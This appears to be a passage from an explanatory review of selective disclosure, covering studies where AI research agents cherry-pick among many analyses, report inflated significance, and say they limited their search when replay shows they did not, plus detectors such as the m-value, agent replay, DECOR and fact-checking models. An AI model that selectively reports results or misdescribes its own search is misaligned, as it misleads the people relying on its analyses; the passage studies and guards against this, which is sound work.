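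Both systems date from 2025 and used models that are now old. Their designers also gave the selection step access to the test scores, so the bias reflects the design as much as the models. Hiding those scores until the end would remove this particular opportunity for bias.

### A hundred analyses and one headline

Even when researchers follow the rules about test data, they can analyse the same numbers in many defensible ways, depending on whom they include, how they measure things and what they adjust for. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this "the garden of forking paths", because a researcher can reach a desired result through a series of reasonable choices without feeling that she is cheating.

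In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents analyse data on four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health, and recorded every step. For each question, they gave 20 agents a persona with one view and 20 agents a persona with the opposing view. All 40 used Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the same data and were told to analyse it rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, reviewing its earlier results as it went, and then chose one of the 100 as its headline finding.

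On every question, the two groups reported different answers, each leaning the way its personas did. For immigration, the researchers compared the agents with 42 human research teams that had analysed the same survey. The teams and agents estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Estimates from human teams that leaned for and against immigration differed by 2.8 percentage points on average, and the two agent groups' estimates differed by 2.0.

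The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures randomly among countries and survey years, which broke any real connection with attitudes to welfare. The gap shrank to 0.8 points, but the agents still disagreed in the direction of their personas.

In the logs, the two groups had nearly identical results after the first round. The gap grew as the agents explored further, and again when they chose their headline result. Two agents with opposing personas saw similar small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent recorded its estimate as a consistent finding that immigration lowers support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries had probably distorted its estimate, then adjusted for them. Either response is reasonable by itself, but the second resembles that of the drug developer who looked for faults only in the trials that disappointed her.

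Ordinary review did little to stop this. An AI reviewer built on a different company's model found no serious error in 137 of the 160 headline analyses (86%), and the results above include only those. People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of the analyses, three people to each, and at least two of the three passed the analysis in 31 cases (78%). The reviewers agreed with one another only loosely. The larger problem is that they saw a description of one analysis and nothing about the other 99, and an honest analyst could have submitted the same description as a selective one.

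Miao and colleagues stress that they told no agent to search for a particular result, but their prompts pushed fairly hard. The pro-immigration prompt, for example, described a scientist who approaches analysis from that perspective and trusts her own judgment about which findings are most credible. Every round began with a reminder of that perspective, and the agent had to end with a single headline. The experiment shows how easily a user can steer an agent without asking for anything improper. It is weaker evidence about what an agent does when nobody has given it an opinion.

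### The m-value

If an agent can run 100 analyses for $1.68, which is what a run cost in this study, it can also show what a reader normally never sees: the results that other reasonable analyses would have produced. Miao and colleagues use this to calculate an "m-value", short for multiverse value. They collect a large set of analyses that have passed review and ask how extreme the reported result is among them:

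m = 2 × the smaller of (the share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (the share at or above it).

Suppose 1,000 acceptable analyses exist, and 15 of them give a result at least as negative as the one in the paper. The smaller share is 15/1,000, and doubling it gives an m of 0.03. The share is doubled because the researcher might equally have reported an extreme positive result.

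The more familiar p-value, unlike the m-value, is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect, assuming that the analysis was fixed in advance. A result can have a very low p-value and still be unusual among analyses. One human team reported a negative effect of immigration 12 standard errors from zero, which would almost never happen by chance. Its m-value was 0.03, which means that only about 66 of the agents' 4,392 acceptable analyses gave a result that negative.

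If the human teams had reported typical analyses, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5% overall and 40% among their statistically significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

It may be, but the m-value measures how typical a result is, not whether it is right. If most of the agents shared a mistake, a team that avoided it would get a low m-value. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried. The human figures also include 897 analyses from only 42 teams, so one team's unusual approach could have counted many times. The m-value also depends on which agents supply the comparison, although a second set of agents built on GPT-5.4 agreed about which results were extreme in 93% of cases. A low m-value is therefore a good reason to ask a researcher why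 she chose her analysis, though sometimes her choice will be justified.

### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested the same agents on different data. They first gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". On such data, a test fixed in advance would produce a statistically significant result about 5% of the time. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 54%, and GPT-6.1-Sol's rate was 88%.

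An agent that tries many analyses and reports the best one makes its p-value look stronger than it is. To correct the p-value, one would need to know how much the agent's choice of analysis depended on the result. Nobody can find that out by asking a human researcher to forget the data and start again, but an agent can start again as often as anyone likes. The procedure works as follows:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports a result, along with the code that produced it.
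2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data and runs that same code on each. This is cheap, because the agent isn't involved.
3. She sorts the subsamples into those where the code gives a p-value at least as low as the reported one and those where it doesn't.
4. She gives the agent a selection of subsamples from each pile, with the original prompt and no memory of the first run, and counts how often it chooses the same analysis again.

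If the agent chooses the analysis equally often whether or not the result looks good, its choice didn't depend on the result and the p-value needs no correction. If it chooses the analysis more often when the result looks good, the reported p-value is too low. The corrected p-value is the reported one times a "selection multiplier", which is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis when the result is at least as good as the reported one, divided by the overall probability that it chooses the analysis.

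In an invented example, an agent reports a p-value of 0.03. On replay, it chooses the same analysis in 60% of the favourable subsamples and 20% of the others. If the analysis is valid and there is no real effect, favourable results should occur 3% of the time, so the agent's overall chance of choosing this analysis is 0.03 × 60% + 0.97 × 20%, or 21.2%. Dividing 60% by 21.2% gives a multiplier of about 2.8. Multiplying the reported p-value by this gives a corrected value of 0.085, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

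Gunsilius and colleagues also show that even a mild preference for good results can raise the rate of false alarms. Suppose an agent chooses an analysis with a probability of one minus its p-value. When there is no real effect, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time will give them in 9.75% of the analyses the agent chooses. In their simulations, the correction brought high rates of false alarms back to nearly 5%.

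On real data, the agents varied in how selectively they reported. Given figures from a well-known minimum wage study and asked for the most statistically compelling result, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when it looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On the immigration survey, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.4 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's statement that it hasn't searched for a good result is therefore poor evidence about what it did.

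The method assumes that the agent accurately describes the analysis it ran and correctly judges whether two analyses match. This assumption may be safer than the reports on unread files suggest, because describing a statistical model is a narrower task than accounting for a whole day's work, and a researcher can check the description against the code. The method also covers only the agent's choices, which is a harder problem. If a person tries five prompts and keeps the answer she likes best, replaying the agent with the prompt that produced it will not reveal the other four.

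### When agents report negative results

AI research agents don't always favour the more impressive result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes agents dropping claims that would have been easier to market and reporting negative results instead. The evidence comes from two case studies, so it can't establish how often this happens.

Differences in what people asked the agents to do may explain much of the conflict. A request for "one compelling, defensible finding" leaves little room to answer that the data show nothing. An agent that reports a significant result has arguably followed the instruction, though it misleads anyone who takes the p-value at face value. A human assistant given the same request would probably do something similar. By contrast, an agent asked to find out whether an idea works can fully answer the question by reporting that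 it doesn't.

Miao and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026, one led by Samuel Asher and the other by Martin Bertran, in which agents inflated their estimates when a prompt openly pushed them to. Ordinary requests, or ones that hinted at a preferred direction, shifted the results only modestly. An agent that stops after one or two analyses has far fewer results to choose from, and in the persona experiment the gap was close to zero after the first round. The larger shifts came after ten reminders of a strongly held belief and a hundred chances to find support for it.

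The rest of the setting can matter even when the prompt is neutral. The AI scientist systems had a selection step that could see test scores, and the file reviewers had a long, dull job that nobody seemed likely to check was finished. The behaviour appeared in both without a persona or a request for something compelling. Because these studies used different models on different tasks, comparing them can't show how much of the behaviour comes from instructions and how much from training. Someone who delegates an analysis can still specify the main analysis before the agent sees the data, tell it that a null result is acceptable, ask how many other analyses it ran, and check that number against the log.

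## How can selective disclosure and slanted framing be detected?

Both sentences in the drug leaflet are true, so a person or program can find what is wrong with it only by comparing it with what the company should have said. When an AI agent reports on its own work, its log can serve as the standard for comparison. For most other reports, the standard has to come from somewhere else, and detection methods differ mainly in where they get it.

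### A record made before the results

A trial register is a public database in which researchers record, before a trial starts, which outcomes they plan to measure. Each entry is dated, so anyone can compare the plan with the published article, much as Turner and colleagues compared articles with the FDA's files.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each of the 67 trials, they looked up the outcomes the researchers had specified before the trial began, then searched the article and its appendices for them. Researchers often have good reasons to change their planned outcomes, so a change counted as correct reporting if they declared it in the article. The CONSORT guidelines, which all five journals had endorsed, require this declaration.

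The researchers had specified 97 primary outcomes and correctly reported 76% of them. They reported only 55% of their 818 secondary outcomes. They also added 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without disclosing that these were new. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that broke the guidelines. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a short factual letter about each of these 58 trials.

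| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The *BMJ* published the team's letters only as online comments, and *The Lancet* took 150 days on average to publish a letter. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had the best record on primary outcomes but rejected every letter, and told the team that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes is acceptable if it doesn't affect a study's main results. A switch may leave a particular trial's main results unaffected, but readers who don't know about the switch can't check.

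Twenty research teams replied to the 23 published letters. In a companion paper, also called *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) report that nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. However, they were judging replies to their own criticism, and some of the teams raised real questions.

One team that compared drugs for resistant high blood pressure said it had chosen its outcomes before "unblinding", when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. If so, the team couldn't have picked outcomes because they made a drug look good, which is a reasonable defence against a charge of cherry-picking. But readers have to take the team's word for what it knew and when, and the guidelines require researchers to declare any change made after a trial begins.

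Another team objected that Goldacre and colleagues had counted a single questionnaire in a trial as several outcomes because patients filled it in several times. That trial contributed 21 of the 365 undeclared outcomes, so the total depends partly on this way of counting. There is a good reason to count this way, though, because a researcher who measures depression at six times and hasn't said which one matters can emphasise the month in which the treatment did best.

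In their audit, Goldacre and colleagues measured departures from the plan but deliberately didn't ask whether each switch made a treatment look better. An earlier review they cite found eight studies that had looked at this, and in those studies switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

A register would have exposed the leaflet's worst omission, because anyone could have looked up the company's other three trials. It would not have prevented "halved" or "generally well tolerated", since a company can report every registered outcome and still describe them all in flattering words. Someone also has to do the checking, which took the team between one and seven hours per trial. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a full pre-trial protocol that the public could read.

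### The source material

If a checker has the same evidence as the sender, she can go through it fact by fact and see what happened to each one. Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, automated this for answers written by language models. Their system, also called DECOR, works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the source material into single facts and gives each a weight: 1 for background, 2 for facts that affect how a reader sees the matter, and 3 for facts that would change the reader's conclusion.
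2. A model then compares each fact with the answer and gives it four scores, one for each expectation in McCornack's Information Manipulation Theory. Quantity covers omission and one-sided emphasis, quality covers falsehood, relation covers changing the subject, and manner covers vague or euphemistic wording. Each score is 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1, where 1 is the most manipulative.
3. The system averages the four scores for each fact, then takes a weighted average over all the facts. The result is a "deception index" between 0 and 1.

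The top weight is close to what lawyers call a material fact. All four facts from the trial reports have that weight in the table below. The scores are one reasonable way to apply the rules to the leaflet.

| Fact in the trial reports | Quantity | Quality | Relation | Manner | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In two trials, heart attacks fell from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
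| Three trials found no effect on heart attacks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| All the patients had already had a heart attack | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Serious bleeding doubled in all five trials | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

The company left out the three failed trials, so they get the worst possible score for quantity. Their other scores are 0 because the company wrote nothing about them that could be false or vague, and the average is only 0.25. A fact that the company mentioned but slightly distorted in all four ways would average 0.33, so a decisive omission would score as the lesser fault.

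Using the highest of the four scores instead of the average would reverse that order, giving the missing trials 1 and the slightly distorted fact 0.33. For the whole leaflet, the index is 0.29 with averages and 0.83 with maximums. A stricter checker could reduce the problem by also scoring the missing trials for relation, on the grounds that the company talked about its successes to avoid its failures. This would raise their average to as much as 0.5.

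Cai and colleagues tested both versions of DECOR on 600 answers by the model DeepSeek-R1, which two experts had labelled deceptive or honest. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would reach 1. Averaging had a higher AUROC than taking the maximum with all 15 scoring models, by between 0.004 and 0.058.

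Cai and colleagues suggest that models tend to mislead moderately in several ways at once, which an average captures better than a maximum. This may be true of their test, but the test differs from the leaflet because its prompts press the model to deceive, for example by inventing a health excuse for a celebrity or an academic award for a speaker's profile. A model that complies will usually break several expectations, including quality. When Cai and colleagues removed one of the four scores at a time, removing quality generally did the most harm. A summary that omits one decisive fact is a different problem, and a tester looking for it should probably report the maximum too.

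The table compares DECOR with other methods on these single answers and on 47 longer conversations. CoT Red-Handed and Constitutional Monitor are earlier methods in which a model rates how suspicious a text looks.

| Method | Single answers | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model whether the text is deceptive | 0.899 | 0.399 |
| Constitutional Monitor | 0.924 | 0.548 |
| CoT Red-Handed | 0.931 | 0.597 |
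| DECOR | 0.935 | 0.654 |

On single answers, DECOR's lead over the next best method is tiny, and simply asking the model did nearly as well. Its main advantage there is showing a human reviewer which facts to look at. On conversations, its lead is larger but much less certain, because few conversations were tested and scores varied considerably between runs. Its score of 0.654 means it would rank a deceptive conversation below an honest one about a third of the time.

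The results also depend on the model used. All the single-answer figures above come from GPT-4o. With Claude Opus 4.6, DECOR reached 0.974. It did best on healthcare, where answers involve concrete facts such as side effects, and worst on education. The experts also disagreed most about education, where they struggled to tell deliberate vagueness from the simplification that teaching requires.

DECOR is best suited to a tester who gives a model evidence and checks how the model uses it. It is no help to the leaflet's reader, who doesn't have the trial reports.

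### Other reports of the same event

A reader who doesn't have the source can compare several accounts of it. In *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built OmiGraph, a system that makes this comparison for social media posts and other short news items.

OmiGraph collects news articles from the few days before a post, keeps those most similar to it, and splits the post and articles into sentences. A language model then compares each sentence of the post with sentences from the articles to identify whether the post has left something out, and generates a possible reason, such as "to downplay the political motivations behind actions". A trained classifier combines this output with an ordinary fake-news detector and labels the post real or fake.

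Adding OmiGraph improved the F1 scores of all nine detectors that Wang and colleagues tried, in both English and Chinese. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector catches more fakes and gives fewer false alarms. Here it is averaged over real and fake posts. One standard detector's F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.75 in English and from 0.79 to 0.84 in Chinese.

The posts were labelled only as real or fake, so these scores can show whether looking for omissions helps to spot fake posts, but not whether OmiGraph identifies the omissions correctly. For example, one post claimed that Chicago had adopted a policy of "protecting criminal aliens who prey on their residents". OmiGraph found that the post had left out the city's plan to sue the federal government over threatened funding cuts. That is useful context, but the post's main fault seems to be that it misdescribes the policy.

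Wang and colleagues also tested a version without any articles, in which a language model generated guesses about what the post might have left out. In English, this gave between half and three-quarters of the improvement. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the model's general knowledge, or from having it analyze the post at all, rather than from the other articles.

An omission alone is weak evidence against a report, because honest journalists leave things out too. The researchers sorted the omissions that the system had identified in 1,000 items and found that fake items more often lacked comparative figures and the views of other people involved, while real items more often simplified a complex issue.

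Comparing sources also fails when every source leaves out the same thing. Lippmann's newspapers all tended to cover the inconvenience of a strike rather than its causes, so a reader who bought five of them might not have noticed the omission. If the drug company's press office had given every journalist the same two trials, comparing their articles would make the leaflet look more reliable than it was.

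### Fact-checkers' labels

Professional fact-checkers consider what a statement leaves out as well as whether it is true. The American organisation PolitiFact uses six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", and several depend partly on omissions. A "true" statement has nothing significant missing. A "half true" one is partly accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context, and a "mostly false" one contains some truth but leaves out critical facts that would give a different impression. The rating depends on what the fact-checker finds in her own research, so she might rate the leaflet's first sentence "half true" or "mostly false" if she found all five trials, but would probably rate it "true" if she found only two.

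This research takes time, so several organisations have tried using language models. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how well 15 models could reproduce PolitiFact's ratings of about 6,100 claims. The table gives F1 scores for three of the models, averaged over the six ratings. The last column shows their scores when they also received the six most relevant summaries from a collection of PolitiFact's articles.

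| Model | Claim only | With web search | With PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

Each summary used for the last column ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the high scores there are less impressive than they look. The system nearly always retrieved the right article, and the models mostly had to recognise it and copy the rating. Web search gave GPT-4o some of the same help, since 46% of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim being checked. Gemini hardly ever cited anything it found.

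The first column is therefore the best guide to how well these models could judge a claim that nobody had checked yet, and the results are poor. They probably understate the models' ability slightly, because confusing "half true" with "mostly true" counted as fully wrong. Models newer than these, which date from early 2025 or before, may do better. But DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models mainly lacked the right information rather than the ability to reason about it.

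DeVerna and colleagues allowed models to answer "not enough information", but the models rarely did, and often in the wrong cases. A reader who asks a chatbot to check a leaflet may therefore get a confident rating based on the same two sentences she just read.

The ratings are also a rough measure of selective disclosure. "Half true" covers both a statement that is partly false and one that is entirely true but incomplete, so counting "half true" ratings gives little information about how often politicians mislead with true evidence. The fact-checker's written explanation is more useful because it includes the missing fact.

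### When the sender chooses the rule afterwards

These methods all detect a sender who departs from some standard, so they can miss a careful sender who looks at the evidence first and then announces a standard that his favourite item meets.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in automated decisions. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have changed a decision, such as how much more a rejected loan applicant would have needed to earn. A decision usually has many correct explanations, so a lender can choose which one to give.

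In one example, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 and has a temporary job. Two of the possible explanations follow.

| She would have got the loan if she had... | Features changed | Distance from her actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| earned €3,000 more and been a man | 2 | 1.044 |
| earned €1,000 more, had a permanent job and been a year older | 3 | 1.025 |

The lender doesn't want to reveal that the decision depended on gender. If his rule is to give the explanation that changes the fewest features, he has to give the first one. But he can give the second one if he says that his rule is to give the closest explanation by a standard distance formula. Both rules are respectable, and an auditor who applied the stated rule would get the same answer and find nothing wrong.

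Hinns and colleagues also tried this on a standard dataset. They generated explanations that avoided changing sex, relationship or marital status, but claimed to have chosen whichever explanation changed the fewest features. An auditor would have found no discrepancies in the first ten cases and eight in the first 100.

Quality scores were no better at revealing the selection. The software used random numbers to search for explanations, and the results varied a lot from run to run. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the batch that avoided the sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted batch, so an auditor looking for signs of poor quality might well have suspected the honest batch.

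An auditor can sometimes show that a lender's account of its decisions cannot be true. For example, if a lender claims to use a simple scoring formula, but its explanations imply that higher income helps women and hurts men, no such formula could have produced those explanations. Such cases are rare. More often, reproducing a result shows that the stated procedure could have led to it, but not how many other procedures the lender tried. For analyses by AI agents, the m-value and replay can partly address this by estimating what else an agent might have reported.

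Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should rely less on detection and more on rules fixed in advance, such as a shared standard for a whole industry. Trial registration rests on the same idea. The drug company could say, perhaps truthfully, that it chose its two trials because they had the longest follow-up, but this explanation would be much more credible if the company had written it down before seeing the results.

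### Judges that are swayed by the framing

Several of these methods use a language model as the judge, and wording that misleads readers can also influence the model. Yun and colleagues found this with spin in medical abstracts. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar effect with news headlines.

One study used 30 real events and 30 invented ones, with five headlines for each. These included a neutral headline, one with emotional wording and an approximate number, and one with a positive slant. Four recent Chinese models rated how misleading each headline was and how serious the event was on five-point scales. Compared with the neutral headline, the emotional one raised the seriousness rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and the positive one lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52.

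The models also rated the emotional headlines as more misleading than the neutral ones. This suggests they detected the slant, but it still shifted their ratings of the event.

Giving the models the full article along with the headline reduced the effect on seriousness by 54% to 80%, depending on the model. The exact figures are uncertain because Zhou and Zhang averaged over events without calculating how much the results might vary with different events. The emotional headline changed both the wording and the number, so its effect can't be attributed to either one.

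A company that uses a model to sort or moderate news should therefore give it the whole article. A researcher who uses a model to measure slant can also have it rate a neutral version of the same facts, to see how much the wording affects the model's rating.

### Do warnings help readers?

The land sale and the secret-number game showed that people often miss omissions and only partly allow for those they know about. Warnings are easy to give, and two recent trials suggest that they can help.

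In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a language model that was trying to change their minds. In the first trial, participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, they each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can have motives other than accuracy and "may present information in a biased or selective way".

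Without the warning, people moved about 8 points out of 100 towards the model's position, although this figure is very uncertain. Combining the two trials, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warning reduced this movement by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). In the second trial, also telling some people which side the model would argue for didn't clearly add to the effect of the general warning.

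There was no clear sign that the warning made people distrust AI altogether. On a 100-point scale, average trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points more among people who had read the warning than among those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval makes an extra drop of more than about 2.4 points unlikely.

However, the warned participants may have become harder to persuade without judging any better. The trials didn't measure whether they noticed what the model had left out, or whether their opinions became more accurate. If some of the model's arguments were good, people who resisted them may have ended up less well informed. Every participant talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, so the results don't show whether the warning would make people discount a fair summary just as much. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether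 warnings make people more discerning or only more sceptical. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and it measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so the protection may fade.

### Questions to put to a report

A prompt more specific than "be careful" may help a reader find the missing fact instead of just doubting everything. Each question below uses the standard from one of the methods above, and the last column applies the question to the leaflet.

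| Question | Where to look for the answer | What a reader of the leaflet might find |
|---|---|---|
| What did the sender plan to report before the results came in? | A register or protocol, as in COMPare | Five registered trials, three of which the leaflet omits |
| Which facts in the source would change my conclusion, and what happened to each? | The original reports, fact by fact, as in DECOR | Doubled bleeding, described as "generally well tolerated" |
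| What do people with other interests say about the same thing? | Independent or rival accounts, as in OmiGraph | A medical journal's remark that all the patients were heart-attack survivors |
| Has anyone already investigated this claim? | A fact-checker's explanation, not just the rating | The name of the missing fact |
| Why did the sender choose this measure, and when? | A rule that the sender stated in advance, as Hinns and colleagues recommend | A relative figure for the benefit and no figure for the harm |
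| Would I react the same way to a plain version? | The full text behind the headline, as in Zhou and Zhang's experiment | "One fewer heart attack and one more serious bleed per 100 patients", even in the two best trials |
| What does the sender want me to believe? | The sender's interests, as in the warning that Orchinik and Rand tested | A company that earns money when people take the drug |

Few people will work through all seven for a leaflet in a waiting room. Someone with time for only one could ask the company how many trials it ran and what the others found. The company then has to disclose the three trials it left out, visibly avoid the question, or tell a lie that anyone with access to the register can expose.
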